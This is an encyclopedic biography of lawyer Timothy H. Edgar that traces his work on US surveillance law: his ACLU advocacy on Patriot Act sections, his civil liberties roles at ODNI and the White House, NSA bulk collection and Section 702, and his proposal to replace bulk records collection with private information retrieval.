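# Timothy H. Edgar: a career in surveillance law, from the ACLU to the intelligence community to Brown University

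## Who is Timothy Edgar, and what did he argue for the ACLU after September 11?

Timothy H. Edgar is an American lawyer who works on surveillance, privacy and cybersecurity. From May 2001 to March 2006 he lobbied Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a private organisation that litigates and lobbies for constitutional rights. He then held three government posts, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He was deputy for civil liberties at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, from June 2006 to August 2009; director of privacy and civil liberties on the White House National Security Staff until November 2010; and senior associate general counsel, back at the Director's office, until December 2012. He has taught at Brown University since 2013 and at Harvard Law School since 2019. Harvard Law School's faculty profile,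 *Timothy H. Edgar*, lists his present title at Brown as professor of the practice of computer science.

Edgar graduated from Dartmouth College in 1994 and from Harvard Law School in 1997, then clerked for a year for Judge Sandra Lynch of the federal appeals court in Boston. At the law firm Shea & Gardner, he worked mostly on mass injury claims and asbestos legislation. In the second half of 2000, he also advised Al Gore's presidential campaign, helping to vet running mates and, after the disputed vote, working on the Supreme Court briefs.

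The ACLU's announcement of Edgar's appointment focused on immigrants and on two 1996 laws that had let the government detain some of them on secret evidence. The September 11 attacks came four months after he started. Over the next three years he testified about immigration detention, border controls, the new Department of Homeland Security and the people detained after the attacks. By 2005 the Patriot Act had become his main subject.

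### The law before and after September 11

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying inside the United States on foreign powers and their agents. Congress passed it after investigations exposed warrantless wiretaps of civil rights leaders and secret break-ins targeting peaceful dissenters. An ordinary search warrant requires probable cause of a crime, and the owner of the house learns of the search. Under FISA, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, hears the government's request in secret and decides whether there is probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The target usually never learns of the surveillance.

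The government does not have to allege a crime. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2005, Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia pressed this point on Maureen Baginski, the FBI's head of intelligence, with the example of a foreign official negotiating a trade deal, and she agreed. The exchange appears in the hearing record, *Implementation of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005).

Much intelligence work, especially collection abroad, falls outside FISA. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets the rules for that work. It limits what agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans, but the limits have wide exceptions, including one for anything that counts as foreign intelligence.

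The Patriot Act became law in October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks. It widened many investigative powers, but Edgar's objection was narrower than the public debate suggested. In *Testimony of National Security Policy Counsel, Timothy H. Edgar*, his May 2005 statement to the House Intelligence Committee, he argued that the "foreign power" test was the only real limit on investigations that don't have to involve a crime. Officials can decide that almost anything is useful intelligence, so little restrains them if they no longer have to connect a search to a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act had removed that requirement for searches of records.

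Congress had set more than a dozen of the Patriot Act's new powers to expire on December 31, 2005, which gave the ACLU a chance to argue for changes. Edgar had testified to the House Intelligence Committee in August 2004 on the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks. In 2005 he applied one of them to the Patriot Act, arguing that the government should show that a power "actually materially enhances security" and that someone adequately supervises its use. Where secrecy made that impossible to judge, he wanted Congress to set a new expiry date and demand more reports.

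### Records of people under no suspicion

Section 215 of the Patriot Act dealt with records. Before 2001, investigators could ask the FISA court for the records of only four kinds of business: common carriers, places of public accommodation such as hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. They also had to give "specific and articulable facts" for believing that the records pertained to an agent of a foreign power. Ken Wainstein, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, presented the Justice Department's case in *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Part II* (Wainstein, 2005). He pointed out that, because the law did not cover feed stores, an investigator could not have used it to learn that a suspect was buying fertiliser in bulk for a bomb.

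Section 215 removed both restrictions. The FBI could now demand "any tangible things" from anyone, if the government certified that it wanted them for an investigation into international terrorism or spying. Edgar read the section as requiring the judge to issue the order after that certification. The recipient could never tell anyone about the order, and the statute made no exception for talking to a lawyer.

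In April 2005, Edgar and his colleague Gregory Nojeim set out the ACLU's objections in *Testimony at an Oversight Hearing on sections 206 and 215* (Nojeim and Edgar, 2005), which Nojeim delivered. They warned that the government could easily obtain the records of thousands of Americans with no link to terrorism. Edgar went further in May, arguing that without a requirement of individual suspicion, the FBI could take entire databases and use software to pick out supposed terrorists. That was a good prediction, since the National Security Agency (NSA) later relied on Section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk.

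He also thought the Act's protection for free speech was weak. It barred investigations of citizens and permanent residents based "solely" on activity that the First Amendment protects, but investigations rarely have only one basis. The bar also did not cover temporary residents, so an inquiry into a foreign student's politics could reach the membership list of a campus group with many American members.

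Wainstein answered that prosecutors had always obtained such records with grand jury subpoenas, which need no judge's approval in advance. Section 215 orders did need that approval, and the Attorney General had to report to Congress twice a year on their use. By March 30, 2005, judges had granted 35 orders, for records such as driver's licences, apartment leases and credit cards, but none for library, bookstore, medical or gun sale records. He also opposed exempting libraries, citing a 2004 case in which investigators followed an associate of al-Qaeda who owned a computer but sent his e-mail from a public library because it wiped its hard drives after each user.

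Section 215 orders differed from grand jury subpoenas in two ways. The recipient of a subpoena can ask a court to quash it, and Section 215 gave no explicit right to do so. A grand jury is also investigating a crime. James Comey, then Deputy Attorney General, unexpectedly helped Edgar's case on this point by testifying that the department would probably turn to a FISA records order only when it had no "criminal hook". Wainstein's 35 orders do show that the department had used the power with restraint up to then. But Edgar was arguing about what the text allowed, and requiring a judge's signature does little to limit that if the judge cannot refuse to sign.

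Although the dispute was heated, the ACLU sought modest changes to Section 215 rather than its repeal. It asked Congress to restore the "agent of a foreign power" test, put a time limit on the gag, let recipients of an order talk to a lawyer, and give them a right to challenge the order in court.

The ACLU wanted the same four changes to Section 505, which concerned national security letters. These are FBI demands for telephone and internet billing records, financial records and credit reports, and no court reviews them before they go out. The FBI had used them for years, but until 2001 it needed the same specific facts about a foreign agent. After that, it only had to assert that an investigation needed the records. Congress later expanded the list of "financial institutions" to include pawnbrokers, car dealers and casinos. Nojeim and Edgar (2005), in *Testimony of Acting Director Gregory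 T. Nojeim*, complained that the government had answered their requests for information about the letters with page after page of blacked-out text, without giving even the total number of letters.

The Justice Department's best argument came from Matthew Berry, one of its policy lawyers, in the hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Material Witness Provisions of the Criminal Code* (2005). He described investigators who see a known al-Qaeda operative have lunch with three strangers and want to know whom the three have been calling. Under the old rule, the investigators could not send a letter to find out, because they did not yet have facts showing that the three were anybody's agents. Berry called this putting the cart before the horse, since they hoped to get those facts with the letter. Nojeim replied that some suspicion about a person should come before access to that person's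 records. Berry added that the FBI could not simply seize anything and had to go to court if a recipient refused.

Nojeim's reply does not fully answer the lunch example, because restoring the old test, as the ACLU asked, would have stopped the investigators. By September 2005 Edgar was backing a compromise for Section 215 that would have let them proceed, since it covered people in contact with a suspected agent of a foreign power. The compromise did not extend to national security letters.

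In *Doe v. Ashcroft* (2004), a federal court in New York had meanwhile struck down the statute authorizing national security letters to telephone and internet companies, because it gave recipients no explicit way to challenge a letter and automatically barred them from disclosing it. The subcommittee's chairman, Howard Coble, noted that these faults lay in the older parts of the statute rather than in the words the Patriot Act had added. The ACLU insisted that the ruling had still voided part of Section 505. Both appear to have been right, because the court threw out the whole provision, including the new words, for defects that were mostly old.

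### Roving wiretaps

A roving wiretap follows a person from phone to phone, so agents don't have to return to court each time the target buys a new one. Criminal investigators had been able to get roving wiretaps since 1986. Section 206 gave intelligence investigators the same power. Wainstein found it absurd that they had ever lacked it, because trained spies and terrorists are better than drug dealers at evading surveillance.

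The ACLU accepted roving wiretaps but objected that Congress had left out two safeguards that apply in criminal cases. A criminal wiretap order has to name either the person or the device, and if the order is roving, agents may listen only while they have reason to think the named person is near the phone. Section 206 did not include the rule about being near the phone, and another law passed soon afterwards dropped the requirement to name the person or device. This allowed what Nojeim and Edgar called a "John Doe" roving wiretap, which specified neither a known person nor a particular phone. It might pick up anyone who fitted a vague description, or anyone else who happened to use the line. They asked Congress to add both safeguards to FISA.

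Wainstein replied that each order applies to a single target, and that the government must describe that target well enough to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign agent. The judge must also find that the target may be acting to thwart surveillance, and court-approved rules restrict what agencies may keep about Americans. Three federal appeals courts had upheld roving wiretaps in criminal investigations, but those wiretaps came with the safeguards that the ACLU wanted to borrow, so the rulings do not settle much about roving wiretaps without them.

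The ACLU's numbers also require some caution. Its statement called intelligence roving wiretaps "far more common" than criminal ones, citing 49 since the Patriot Act passed, compared with nine federal criminal ones in 2002 and six in 2003. But the 49 cover about three and a half years, so the annual rate was about 14, perhaps twice the criminal rate.

### The wall between police and spies

Before 2001, rules and habits that officials called "the wall" had kept criminal investigators and intelligence officers from sharing what they knew, and many people blamed the wall for the failure to stop the attacks. Section 203(b) let criminal investigators share wiretap material with intelligence agencies, and 203(d) let them share foreign intelligence from any criminal investigation. This was the hardest of the powers to oppose, and Edgar did not really oppose it when he appeared in person at the April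 2005 hearing. He said the ACLU supported sharing, and he agreed with the government's witnesses that the wall had been largely a misunderstanding about what the law allowed.

Edgar worried that agents would open criminal cases as a pretext for gathering intelligence, because criminal search warrants are an effective way to gather it. He cited raids in Northern Virginia in March 2002, when agents searched two Islamic academic institutions and the homes of people who worked there, with warrants for anything "referencing in any way" a designated terrorist. They took thousands of items, including Sunday school emergency forms. Three years later, neither institution had been charged, and officials had told the *Washington Post* that the raids were partly an intelligence probe. Edgar concluded that the files had probably gone to intelligence agencies, and perhaps to the governments of countries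 whose dissidents worked at the institutions.

Barry Sabin, the Justice Department's counterterrorism chief, called this inaccurate. He said the investigation had produced two convictions, including a guilty plea by the founder of two of the raided organisations, and that a federal judge had approved the warrants. He added that a complaint about warrants had nothing to do with Section 203. Edgar answered that the convictions involved organisations other than the two he was talking about. He seems to have been right about that, since Sabin's account did not mention either institution. But Sabin's point about Section 203 has some merit, because Edgar inferred the sharing from the officials' remarks to the newspaper and offered no direct evidence of it.

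The two men also disagreed about the existing protection. Sabin pointed to guidelines from the Attorney General that put special limits on information about Americans. Edgar found that, for their requirements, the guidelines referred to Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies keep and pass on foreign intelligence. Section 203 already covers foreign intelligence, so it was hard to see what the guidelines added. Edgar proposed that the government notify a court whenever it shared criminal material, state its good-faith basis for the criminal case, and explain itself if it never brought charges. He also wanted Sections 203(b) and (d) renewed only for a further trial period. Sabin and Baginski warned that letting 203(b) lapse might leave the FBI free to share a wiretap with Britain's MI5 but not with the CIA.

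Edgar also told the Intelligence Committee that Section 218 tempted prosecutors to use FISA when they lacked the evidence for an ordinary warrant. Officials once had to certify that foreign intelligence was the primary purpose of a FISA search, but Section 218 made it enough for intelligence to be "a significant purpose". He cited Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer and convert to Islam whom the FBI linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a mistaken fingerprint match. Agents secretly entered his home under FISA, copied four hard drives and took DNA samples. The Justice Department maintained that it could probably have got the order under the old rule. Edgar conceded that nobody could know, but said that the department would at least have had to prove it. He wanted the FISA court to have the power to stop prosecutors from directing intelligence investigations, and defendants to have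 a way of contesting FISA evidence, but he did not want to restore the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations.

### An alliance with the right

The ACLU needed conservative allies to influence a Republican Congress. In March 2005 it announced that it had joined several conservative organisations in a group called Patriots to Restore Checks and Balances. The group's chairman was Bob Barr, a former Republican congressman from Georgia who had led the drive to impeach President Clinton. The American Conservative Union and Americans for Tax Reform were members, and Fox News also listed the Free Congress Foundation. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the effort had the support of the influential conservatives Grover Norquist, David Keene and Phyllis Schlafly. Gun-rights groups, including the Second Amendment Foundation, campaigned on the same side.

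Edgar "spearheaded" the ACLU's left-right coalition, according to both his *Curriculum Vitae* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Biography of Timothy H. Edgar*, from a hearing at which he later testified. The ACLU and conservatives had worked together before the coalition formed. Barr had been a sponsor of the bill against secret evidence that the ACLU assigned to Edgar when it hired him. During the debate over the 9/11 Commission's proposals, the ACLU and the American Conservative Union had bought a joint newspaper advertisement asking Congress not to slip new Patriot Act powers into the resulting law.

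The coalition concentrated on sections 213, 215 and 802, according to the American Booksellers Association's *Conservative Groups and ACLU Demand Patriot Act Amendments*. Section 802 defined domestic terrorism. Section 213 let agents search a home in an ordinary criminal case and tell the owner later. Edgar stressed that few of these searches involved terrorism. In *Memo to Interested Persons*, which he circulated in September 2005, he wrote that 88 per cent of delayed-notice searches were in ordinary cases, but the figures he quotes, 117 out of 153, come to 76 per cent.

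### What the renewal changed

The memo went out as House and Senate negotiators were about to reconcile two renewal bills. Edgar preferred the Senate bill, which had passed unanimously with votes from both critics of the Patriot Act and its firmest defenders. It would have required the government to support a Section 215 order with facts showing that the records were relevant and had some connection to a suspected agent, the agent's activities, or a person in contact with the agent. The House bill would have required only relevance, and people who broke the gag on a national security letter could have faced up to five years in prison. Edgar disliked that both bills would have required a court reviewing a gag to treat the government's claim about national security as conclusive.

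In December, the negotiators reported a bill that would make 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent and give Sections 206 and 215 closer oversight and a new expiry date at the end of 2009 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Congress extended the old deadline to February 3, 2006 while debate continued. The final law also set up court review of national security letters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*.

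Edgar got part of what he had asked for. Recipients of letters could go to court, and the two powers he had attacked hardest stayed temporary. He lost on Sections 203 and 218, which became permanent. On Section 215, the Act adopted a weaker version of the Senate's idea. A link to a suspected agent now created a presumption that records were relevant, but records without such a link could still qualify.

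President George W. Bush signed the renewal in March 2006, and Edgar left the ACLU the same month. In June he became deputy to the civil liberties officer for the Director of National Intelligence. A 2004 law had created both the Director's job and the civil liberties officer's.

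## What did Edgar do inside the intelligence community and the White House?

Edgar left the ACLU because he hoped to do more about surveillance from inside the government, as he explains in his book *Beyond Snowden* (Brookings Institution Press, 2017). The title refers to Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked a large number of secret documents in June 2013. At the ACLU, Edgar could tell Congress what an agency might do with a new power, but secrecy kept him from finding out what it was doing. He was offered the government job in early 2006, according to a statement he gave Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, ten years later. He thought senior officials were taking a chance on him.

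Others found the appointment surprising too. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Casts a Wide Net to Hire* said that intelligence agencies usually recruit from a small pool of people who can get security clearances immediately. It called the hiring of a Georgetown University historian a welcome sign of change and Edgar's hiring "even more remarkable". It also quoted an e-mail in which Edgar told former colleagues that he looked forward to "continuing to defend civil liberties within the government".

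### An office that could object but not forbid

Edgar worked under Alex Joel, who had been Civil Liberties Protection Officer since the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) opened in 2005 and reported directly to the Director. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post, requires the officer to ensure that the agencies' policies protect privacy and civil liberties, check that ODNI itself obeys the law, and look into complaints. The officer can refer possible abuses to an inspector general but cannot veto a programme.

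Edgar could therefore review a programme, advise on it and object to it, but he had to persuade somebody else to act. If he failed, he could not take his objections to the public. He had signed a nondisclosure agreement and received a top-secret clearance in 2006, according to the court's opinion in *Edgar v. Coats*, a later lawsuit over what former officials may publish. In *Beyond Snowden* he calls himself "an authorized whistleblower", whose job was to raise the objections that many people later said Snowden should have raised internally. There was also little independent oversight outside the agencies. Congress had set up a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but it had no members from early 2008 until 2012.

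People who knew the system disagree somewhat about how much influence Edgar had. Robert Litt, ODNI's general counsel under President Obama, thought the government had benefited from including a former ACLU lawyer in its discussions, though it did not always adopt his views (Litt (2017), in *Transparency, Public Service, and Foreign Intelligence*). Eoyang (2017), a former House Intelligence Committee staff member, wrote in *A Wonk's Dilemma* that Edgar was one of the mid-level people whom the surveillance debate needs but who are not its central actors. Eoyang also noted that Edgar's book never takes the reader inside the meetings where decisions were made, but allowed that secrecy may explain some of that.

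Joel gave a more specific example in *"Beyond Snowden" and Transparency on Section 702*, an article for the national security law website Lawfare. He was still grateful that Edgar had pushed the office to meet advocacy groups directly. The early meetings were difficult because the government had not yet released the information needed to answer the groups' main questions.

### The telephone records

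In 2005 Edgar had warned that Section 215 of the Patriot Act would let the government take entire databases. By the time he had his clearance, the government was doing so. PBS NewsHour's *From the Archives* (2013) reported that Senator Dianne Feinstein, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June 2013 that the collection of telephone records had gone on for at least seven years, which takes it back to about the month Edgar started. The public already knew a little about it then, and PBS had broadcast a debate on the NSA's telephone surveillance in May 2006. But the public did not know that the government was about to use Section 215 as the legal basis for the collection, with the FISA court's secret approval.

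An order under the programme ran for about 90 days and required a telephone company to give the NSA "all call detail records" every day, according to *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014). These records show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Edgar described the rules for using them in a 2013 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted. Before searching, an analyst needed "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a number was connected to an international terrorist organisation. The analyst could then trace the network of numbers in contact with that number. Lawyers in several agencies administered the safeguards, and the FISA court and Congress oversaw the whole process.

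So the programme did require individual suspicion, but at a later stage than Edgar had wanted. The ACLU had asked for suspicion before the government obtained a person's records, whereas under the programme the government obtained everybody's records and needed suspicion only to search them. The protection then depended on the NSA following its own rules, which it did not always do. In March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton of the FISA court found that the agency had been checking incoming records against thousands of numbers that did not meet the standard. For several months Walton made it get the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies. In his essay, Edgar credited the NSA with overhauling its systems and creating a compliance office after such problems came to light.

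Edgar learned of bulk collection after he joined the government. The agencies' use of their powers went beyond the most alarming scenarios he had imagined at the ACLU, but he was equally surprised by how seriously officials took the rules. *Snowden's Legacy*, a German news report on his Bundestag appearance, dates his shock at the NSA's reach to his later White House job, but his own book places it earlier.

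He had some influence over those rules. He worked with lawyers and technologists on privacy safeguards for the NSA programmes then in the news, as he said in Brown University's *Visiting Fellow Timothy Edgar comments on NSA surveillance, privacy rights* (2013). He learned from this that lawyers and policy officials have to listen to computer scientists. But he could not stop the collection, and he and like-minded colleagues made little progress toward a public discussion of it, because top officials had decided to keep the programmes secret.

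Edgar (2017), in *Why the NSA Should Thank Edward Snowden*, summed up his achievement as helping to put the NSA's programmes "on firmer legal ground". This claim is hard to accept for the telephone records programme, which a federal appeals court held unlawful in 2015 because Section 215 had never authorised it. It is easier to defend for the surveillance that Congress brought under FISA in 2008.

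### How Section 702 works

After September 11, President Bush let the NSA intercept some international communications without going to the FISA court. The *New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005. Over the next three years, the administration moved this surveillance under the court's supervision. Edgar later described the change in a talk at Yale, according to Keshav Raghavan of the *Yale Daily News*. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and then, in July 2008, the FISA Amendments Act, which contains Section 702. Edgar's office reviewed the new powers.

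The law dealt with a problem that arose when foreigners in other countries e-mailed each other and an American company stored their messages in the United States. The old FISA could require an individual court order to collect those messages there, although it did not restrict the NSA from intercepting them abroad.

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead send certifications to the FISA court once a year. Each certification covers a category of foreign intelligence and comes with the government's rules for choosing targets and handling the communications it collects. A judge decides whether the certifications contain what the statute requires, and whether the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The judge does not approve individual targets. Joel's Lawfare article reports 106,469 targets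 in 2016, and *Beyond Snowden* attributes more than 100,000 to a single court order.

The targeting rules require the NSA analyst who chooses a target to reasonably believe that the person is a foreigner outside the United States, and to expect the person to possess, send or receive foreign intelligence. The law forbids targeting Americans anywhere, or targeting a foreigner as a way of targeting a particular American.

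The government can then compel American companies to help. Under the Prism programme, technology companies hand over stored e-mails and other communications. Under "upstream" collection, telecommunications companies give the NSA access to data as it crosses the internet's main cables and switches.

If the target is an arms dealer in Karachi who writes to a cousin in Ohio, the NSA also gets the cousin's messages, without a warrant for the cousin. Officials call this incidental collection. Once the government has the messages, minimisation rules limit how long agencies may keep them and when they may share them or identify the American. In 2016, 3,914 NSA reports drawing on Section 702 contained the identity of at least one "US person", a term that covers citizens and permanent residents.

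Agencies can also search the stored messages for a particular American. Critics call this a backdoor search, because the government would need an individual court order to target that person. Under the rules Joel described in 2017, the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency could search only for foreign intelligence, while the FBI, which received a small part of the collection, could also look for evidence of crimes. In 2016, the NSA and CIA used 5,288 search terms about known Americans to search the contents of communications.

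For the FBI, Joel reported one case that year. That figure counts only the times an analyst looking for evidence of an ordinary crime received and read a result about an American. The government later published an estimate of all the FBI's searches for Americans' data, which was up to 3.4 million for 2021.

The NSA's first procedures under the law barred it from searching this material for information about Americans. The FISA court lifted that ban in 2011 at the government's request, after Edgar had moved to other work.

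Edgar calls this kind of collection "transnational surveillance", because the target is abroad but the data is in the United States. In Brown University's *Can we have security and privacy in an age of mass surveillance?* (2017), he said he had helped to design the system for overseeing it. A critic of his book disputed the design in Lawfare's *'Beyond Snowden' Falls Short on Upcoming Section 702 Re-authorization Debate*, writing that Edgar had promoted the law's approach to incidental collection while in government and still called its basic model correct, but never explained why an American's privacy should depend on which person in a conversation is the target.

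The cousin in Ohio loses the same privacy either way. One answer is that the NSA can't know in advance who will write to a foreign target, so it can't get a warrant for each correspondent before it collects the messages. But that doesn't justify letting an agency search for the cousin by name without a warrant afterwards.

Section 702 was also much looser than the law Edgar had defended at the ACLU. In 2005 he had championed the "foreign power" test, but Section 702 does not require any link to a foreign power, and a foreigner who merely has useful information can qualify as a target. Still, FISA had never protected that foreigner from interception abroad, and Section 702 was more supervised than the secret programme it replaced, which had operated without the court.

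### The watchlist, Executive Order 12333 and cybersecurity

Edgar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists three more reviews from these years but does not give their findings. One concerned redress for people on the terrorist watchlist, which officials use to screen air passengers, visa applicants and others. Travellers who shared a name with a suspect, or whom an agency had listed by mistake, could face repeated delays or miss flights. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security opened a single channel for their complaints. A complaint could lead to a correction, but the government generally would not tell travellers whether they had been on the list, so it was hard for them to know what to contest.

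Another review concerned Executive Order 12333, which President Bush revised in July 2008. The changes mostly added the new Director of National Intelligence to the 27-year-old order and left the rules on Americans' information largely alone. The exception for foreign intelligence, which Edgar had criticised in 2005, remained, so he either did not press the point or failed to persuade others.

Edgar also worked on the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, which Bush had begun in January 2008, largely to protect the government's own networks. It included Einstein, an intrusion-detection system that inspected traffic between federal agencies and the internet. Einstein looked for malicious code, but it could also pick up messages that members of the public sent to agencies. The lawyers had to work out when this was legal and what the government could do with the results. Their review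 won the intelligence community's "legal team of the year" award. Cybersecurity also became the basis of Edgar's next job.

### At the White House

In a speech on cybersecurity on May 29, 2009, President Obama promised to appoint a White House official "specifically dedicated to safeguarding the privacy and civil liberties of the American people". He also promised that the government would not monitor private networks or internet traffic as part of its cybersecurity work. In August, Edgar took the post on loan from ODNI, becoming the first director of privacy and civil liberties on the National Security Staff. The Century Foundation, a think tank that later published his work, says the job was in the staff's Cybersecurity Directorate.

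In this post, he chaired a subcommittee on privacy, civil liberties and cybersecurity that brought together the chief privacy and civil liberties officers of the major departments and agencies. He also represented the National Security Staff in groups that dealt with personal data, internet freedom and technology. The job was advisory, like the one at ODNI.

He also chaired a working group on privacy and security for the Open Government Initiative, Obama's effort to make agencies publish more of their data. Publishing more data increased the risk that someone could identify people by combining sets of records, even if agencies had removed the names.

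Edgar also worked on consumer privacy and online identity, according to BU Law's *Former White House Director Discusses Balance Between Data Privacy and National Security*. The White House published a draft National Strategy for Trusted Identities in Cyberspace in June 2010. Under the proposal, people could get a secure credential from a company or another provider of their choice and use it on many websites instead of keeping dozens of passwords. A well-designed credential could prove that its holder was over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth, but poor design would let somebody track the holder from site to site. Participation would be voluntary, and the government would not issue a national identity card. Obama signed the final version in April 2011, after Edgar had left the White House.

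BU Law's report on his lecture also attributes to Edgar the claim that the White House had not considered cybersecurity, privacy and civil liberties before 2009. That is an overstatement, because Peter Swire had coordinated privacy policy from the White House budget office under President Clinton. Edgar was the first to do this kind of work on the national security staff.

The same report lists a review of NSA surveillance among his duties, and this was the one he cared about most. Obama had promised during his campaign to review Bush's surveillance programmes, and Edgar had high hopes. But by Edgar's account, Obama continued the programmes and even expanded some, and his top aides showed little interest in reform until the Snowden leaks forced them to act.

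The design of the job may have contributed to this. It came out of a speech on cybersecurity, and when Edgar summarized his duties, he mentioned cybersecurity, open government and internet freedom but not the NSA. His position let him raise surveillance reform, but nobody above him had asked for it. Congress and the FISA court had also recently approved much of what the NSA was doing, which gave a new administration an easy reason to leave it alone.

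### Back to ODNI

In November 2010 Edgar returned to ODNI as senior associate general counsel. He advised the Program Manager for the Information Sharing Environment. The 2004 intelligence law had also created this position, to help agencies ranging from police forces to the military and the State Department exchange information about terrorism securely. Edgar had argued in 2005 that such sharing needed better safeguards.

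That same month, WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables that an Army intelligence analyst had copied from a shared government network. Officials who had spent years urging agencies to share more now had to worry about how much each user could see. In October 2011, Obama ordered stronger protection for classified networks and put a new office for sharing and safeguarding information under the Program Manager.

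Edgar left the post in December 2012, the month Congress renewed Section 702 for five years. He formally resigned in June 2013, which is why some biographies give that year. He expected never to speak or write publicly about his classified work. A few days after he resigned, newspapers began publishing the Snowden documents, which described programmes he had worked on.

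## What did Edgar conclude about reforming NSA surveillance?

The first news story based on Snowden's documents, in June 2013, revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under Section 215. Later stories described the Prism programme, spying on friendly leaders such as German chancellor Angela Merkel, and NSA efforts to weaken encryption.

The government soon confirmed many of the programmes, so Edgar could discuss them in public. On September 26, 2013, he testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee at an open hearing, which Wakeman calls a rarity in *September 26 Senate Committee Hearing on FISA*. He called his statement "A Shield and a Sword", an image he reused in *Beyond Snowden*. FISA had been a shield for civil liberties, but after September 11 it also became a sword, because the government used it to compel companies to help with surveillance. Over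 the next four years, Edgar argued for keeping most of that surveillance and bringing much more of it under the law.

### Why protecting only Americans fails Americans

Congress wrote FISA in the 1970s on the assumption that spying abroad hardly affects Americans. Edgar called that assumption faulty and outdated in his 2017 interview with Brown University. When two people in Chicago exchange e-mails, their provider may copy the messages to a data centre in Ireland. If the NSA picks up the copy abroad without targeting either person, FISA does not apply. Only Executive Order 12333 applies, and no court enforces it. Snowden's documents showed a similar practice, in which the NSA and its British counterpart copied data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres.

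Edgar concluded that Americans could protect their own privacy only by better protecting everyone's. The Chicago example doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that Americans need protection for data that travels abroad, but Congress could try to provide that by making the NSA discard whatever it recognises as American. Protecting foreigners for their own sake required the further claim that privacy is a universal right, which Edgar made in January 2014 in *A Way Forward on Bulk Collection* (Edgar, 2014).

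Edgar was responding to President Obama's speech announcing new limits on the NSA. Presidential Policy Directive 28, issued the same day, gave foreigners some of the protections that already covered Americans' data, such as limits on how long agencies could keep it. It also allowed signals intelligence that the NSA collected in bulk to be used for only six purposes: countering espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American or allied forces, and transnational crime. Edgar thought the speech was right in substance and tone, but he considered the rules themselves fairly modest. That seems fair, since six purposes that broad leave room for a great deal of bulk collection.

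### What secrecy cost

Edgar also argued that secrecy had hurt the agencies. When the leaks began, officials gave their usual defence that they spied on foreigners and had strict rules for Americans. American technology companies have customers all over the world, and officials were in effect telling those customers that their privacy did not count. Industry groups put the potential loss of business at between $35 billion and $180 billion. The groups had an interest in a high number and the range is wide, so the estimates mainly show that the companies were worried.

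The government then began to declassify documents, including thousands of pages of FISA court opinions. Edgar told Brown that the public had learned at least as much from these releases as from Snowden. The agencies also started to publish how many targets they had. They had previously published only the number of court orders, which was not very informative because one order could cover tens of thousands of people.

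By 2016 Edgar was claiming that the reforms had made the NSA more effective as well as more open. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre that hosted a talk on his book, noted that this ran against conventional wisdom. The public evidence supports a weaker claim, that openness did not shrink the Section 702 programme. The number of targets grew by about a fifth between 2013 and 2016. Outsiders cannot measure whether the intelligence got any better.

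### Searching records without copying them

Edgar thought the telephone records programme had value for national security. But he worried about abuse, and about theft, because a store of the whole nation's call records would attract foreign governments. Obama wanted to keep the programme's capabilities without the government holding the records. The obvious alternatives were to leave them with the telephone companies or give them to a third party, and Obama saw problems with both.

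Edgar proposed phasing out the programme and replacing it with cryptography. He had described the idea to the Senate in 2013. With a technique called private information retrieval, the NSA could search a company's database without revealing to the company what it was looking for or copying the whole database.

In a simplified example, a company holds four records, the numbers 5, 8, 2 and 9, and the NSA wants the third. The NSA sends the company encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The company can't tell which one is the 1, but it can still do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. It multiplies each record by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. The total is 2, still encrypted, and only the NSA can decrypt it. The company has provided the record without learning which one the NSA wanted.

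In this example, the NSA could also learn all four records by sending 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, because the total would be 9,285 and each digit would be one of the records. Brown University's *Are Compliance and Privacy Always at Odds?* notes that the real technique likewise protects the NSA's query but does not necessarily protect everyone else's records from the NSA. The company also cannot tell whether a hidden query is legal. A stronger method called oblivious transfer solves the first problem. To solve the second, a judge could, for example, digitally sign each query before the company answered it. Edgar's proposal was therefore technically sound, but it needed more safeguards than his short description suggested.

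Other difficulties were practical. The blog emptywheel's *The Privacy Problems (?) of Outsourcing the Dragnet* pointed to the NSA technicians who removed pizza parlours, voicemail numbers and telemarketers from the records before analysts searched them, since otherwise two strangers who order from the same pizzeria would look like associates. The technicians worked directly with readable records and had to use judgement, so moving their job to the telephone companies would raise its own privacy questions.

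Edgar himself pointed out that the NSA can search only what a company has kept, and companies might not keep call records long enough. He thought a law forcing them to keep records longer might be worse for privacy than the NSA's programme, because the records would then be available for many purposes besides tracing terrorists.

Obama had asked for a study of whether software could replace bulk collection, and a National Research Council committee reported in January 2015 that nothing could fully replace it. Dilanian (2015), in *Science panel*, gives the committee's main example of a newly identified terror suspect whose past communications the NSA may want to see but which might not have been saved. The committee took no position on whether bulk collection was worthwhile. Edgar accepted the committee's conclusion but thought the report's dismissive tone would discourage people from using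 the techniques that did exist.

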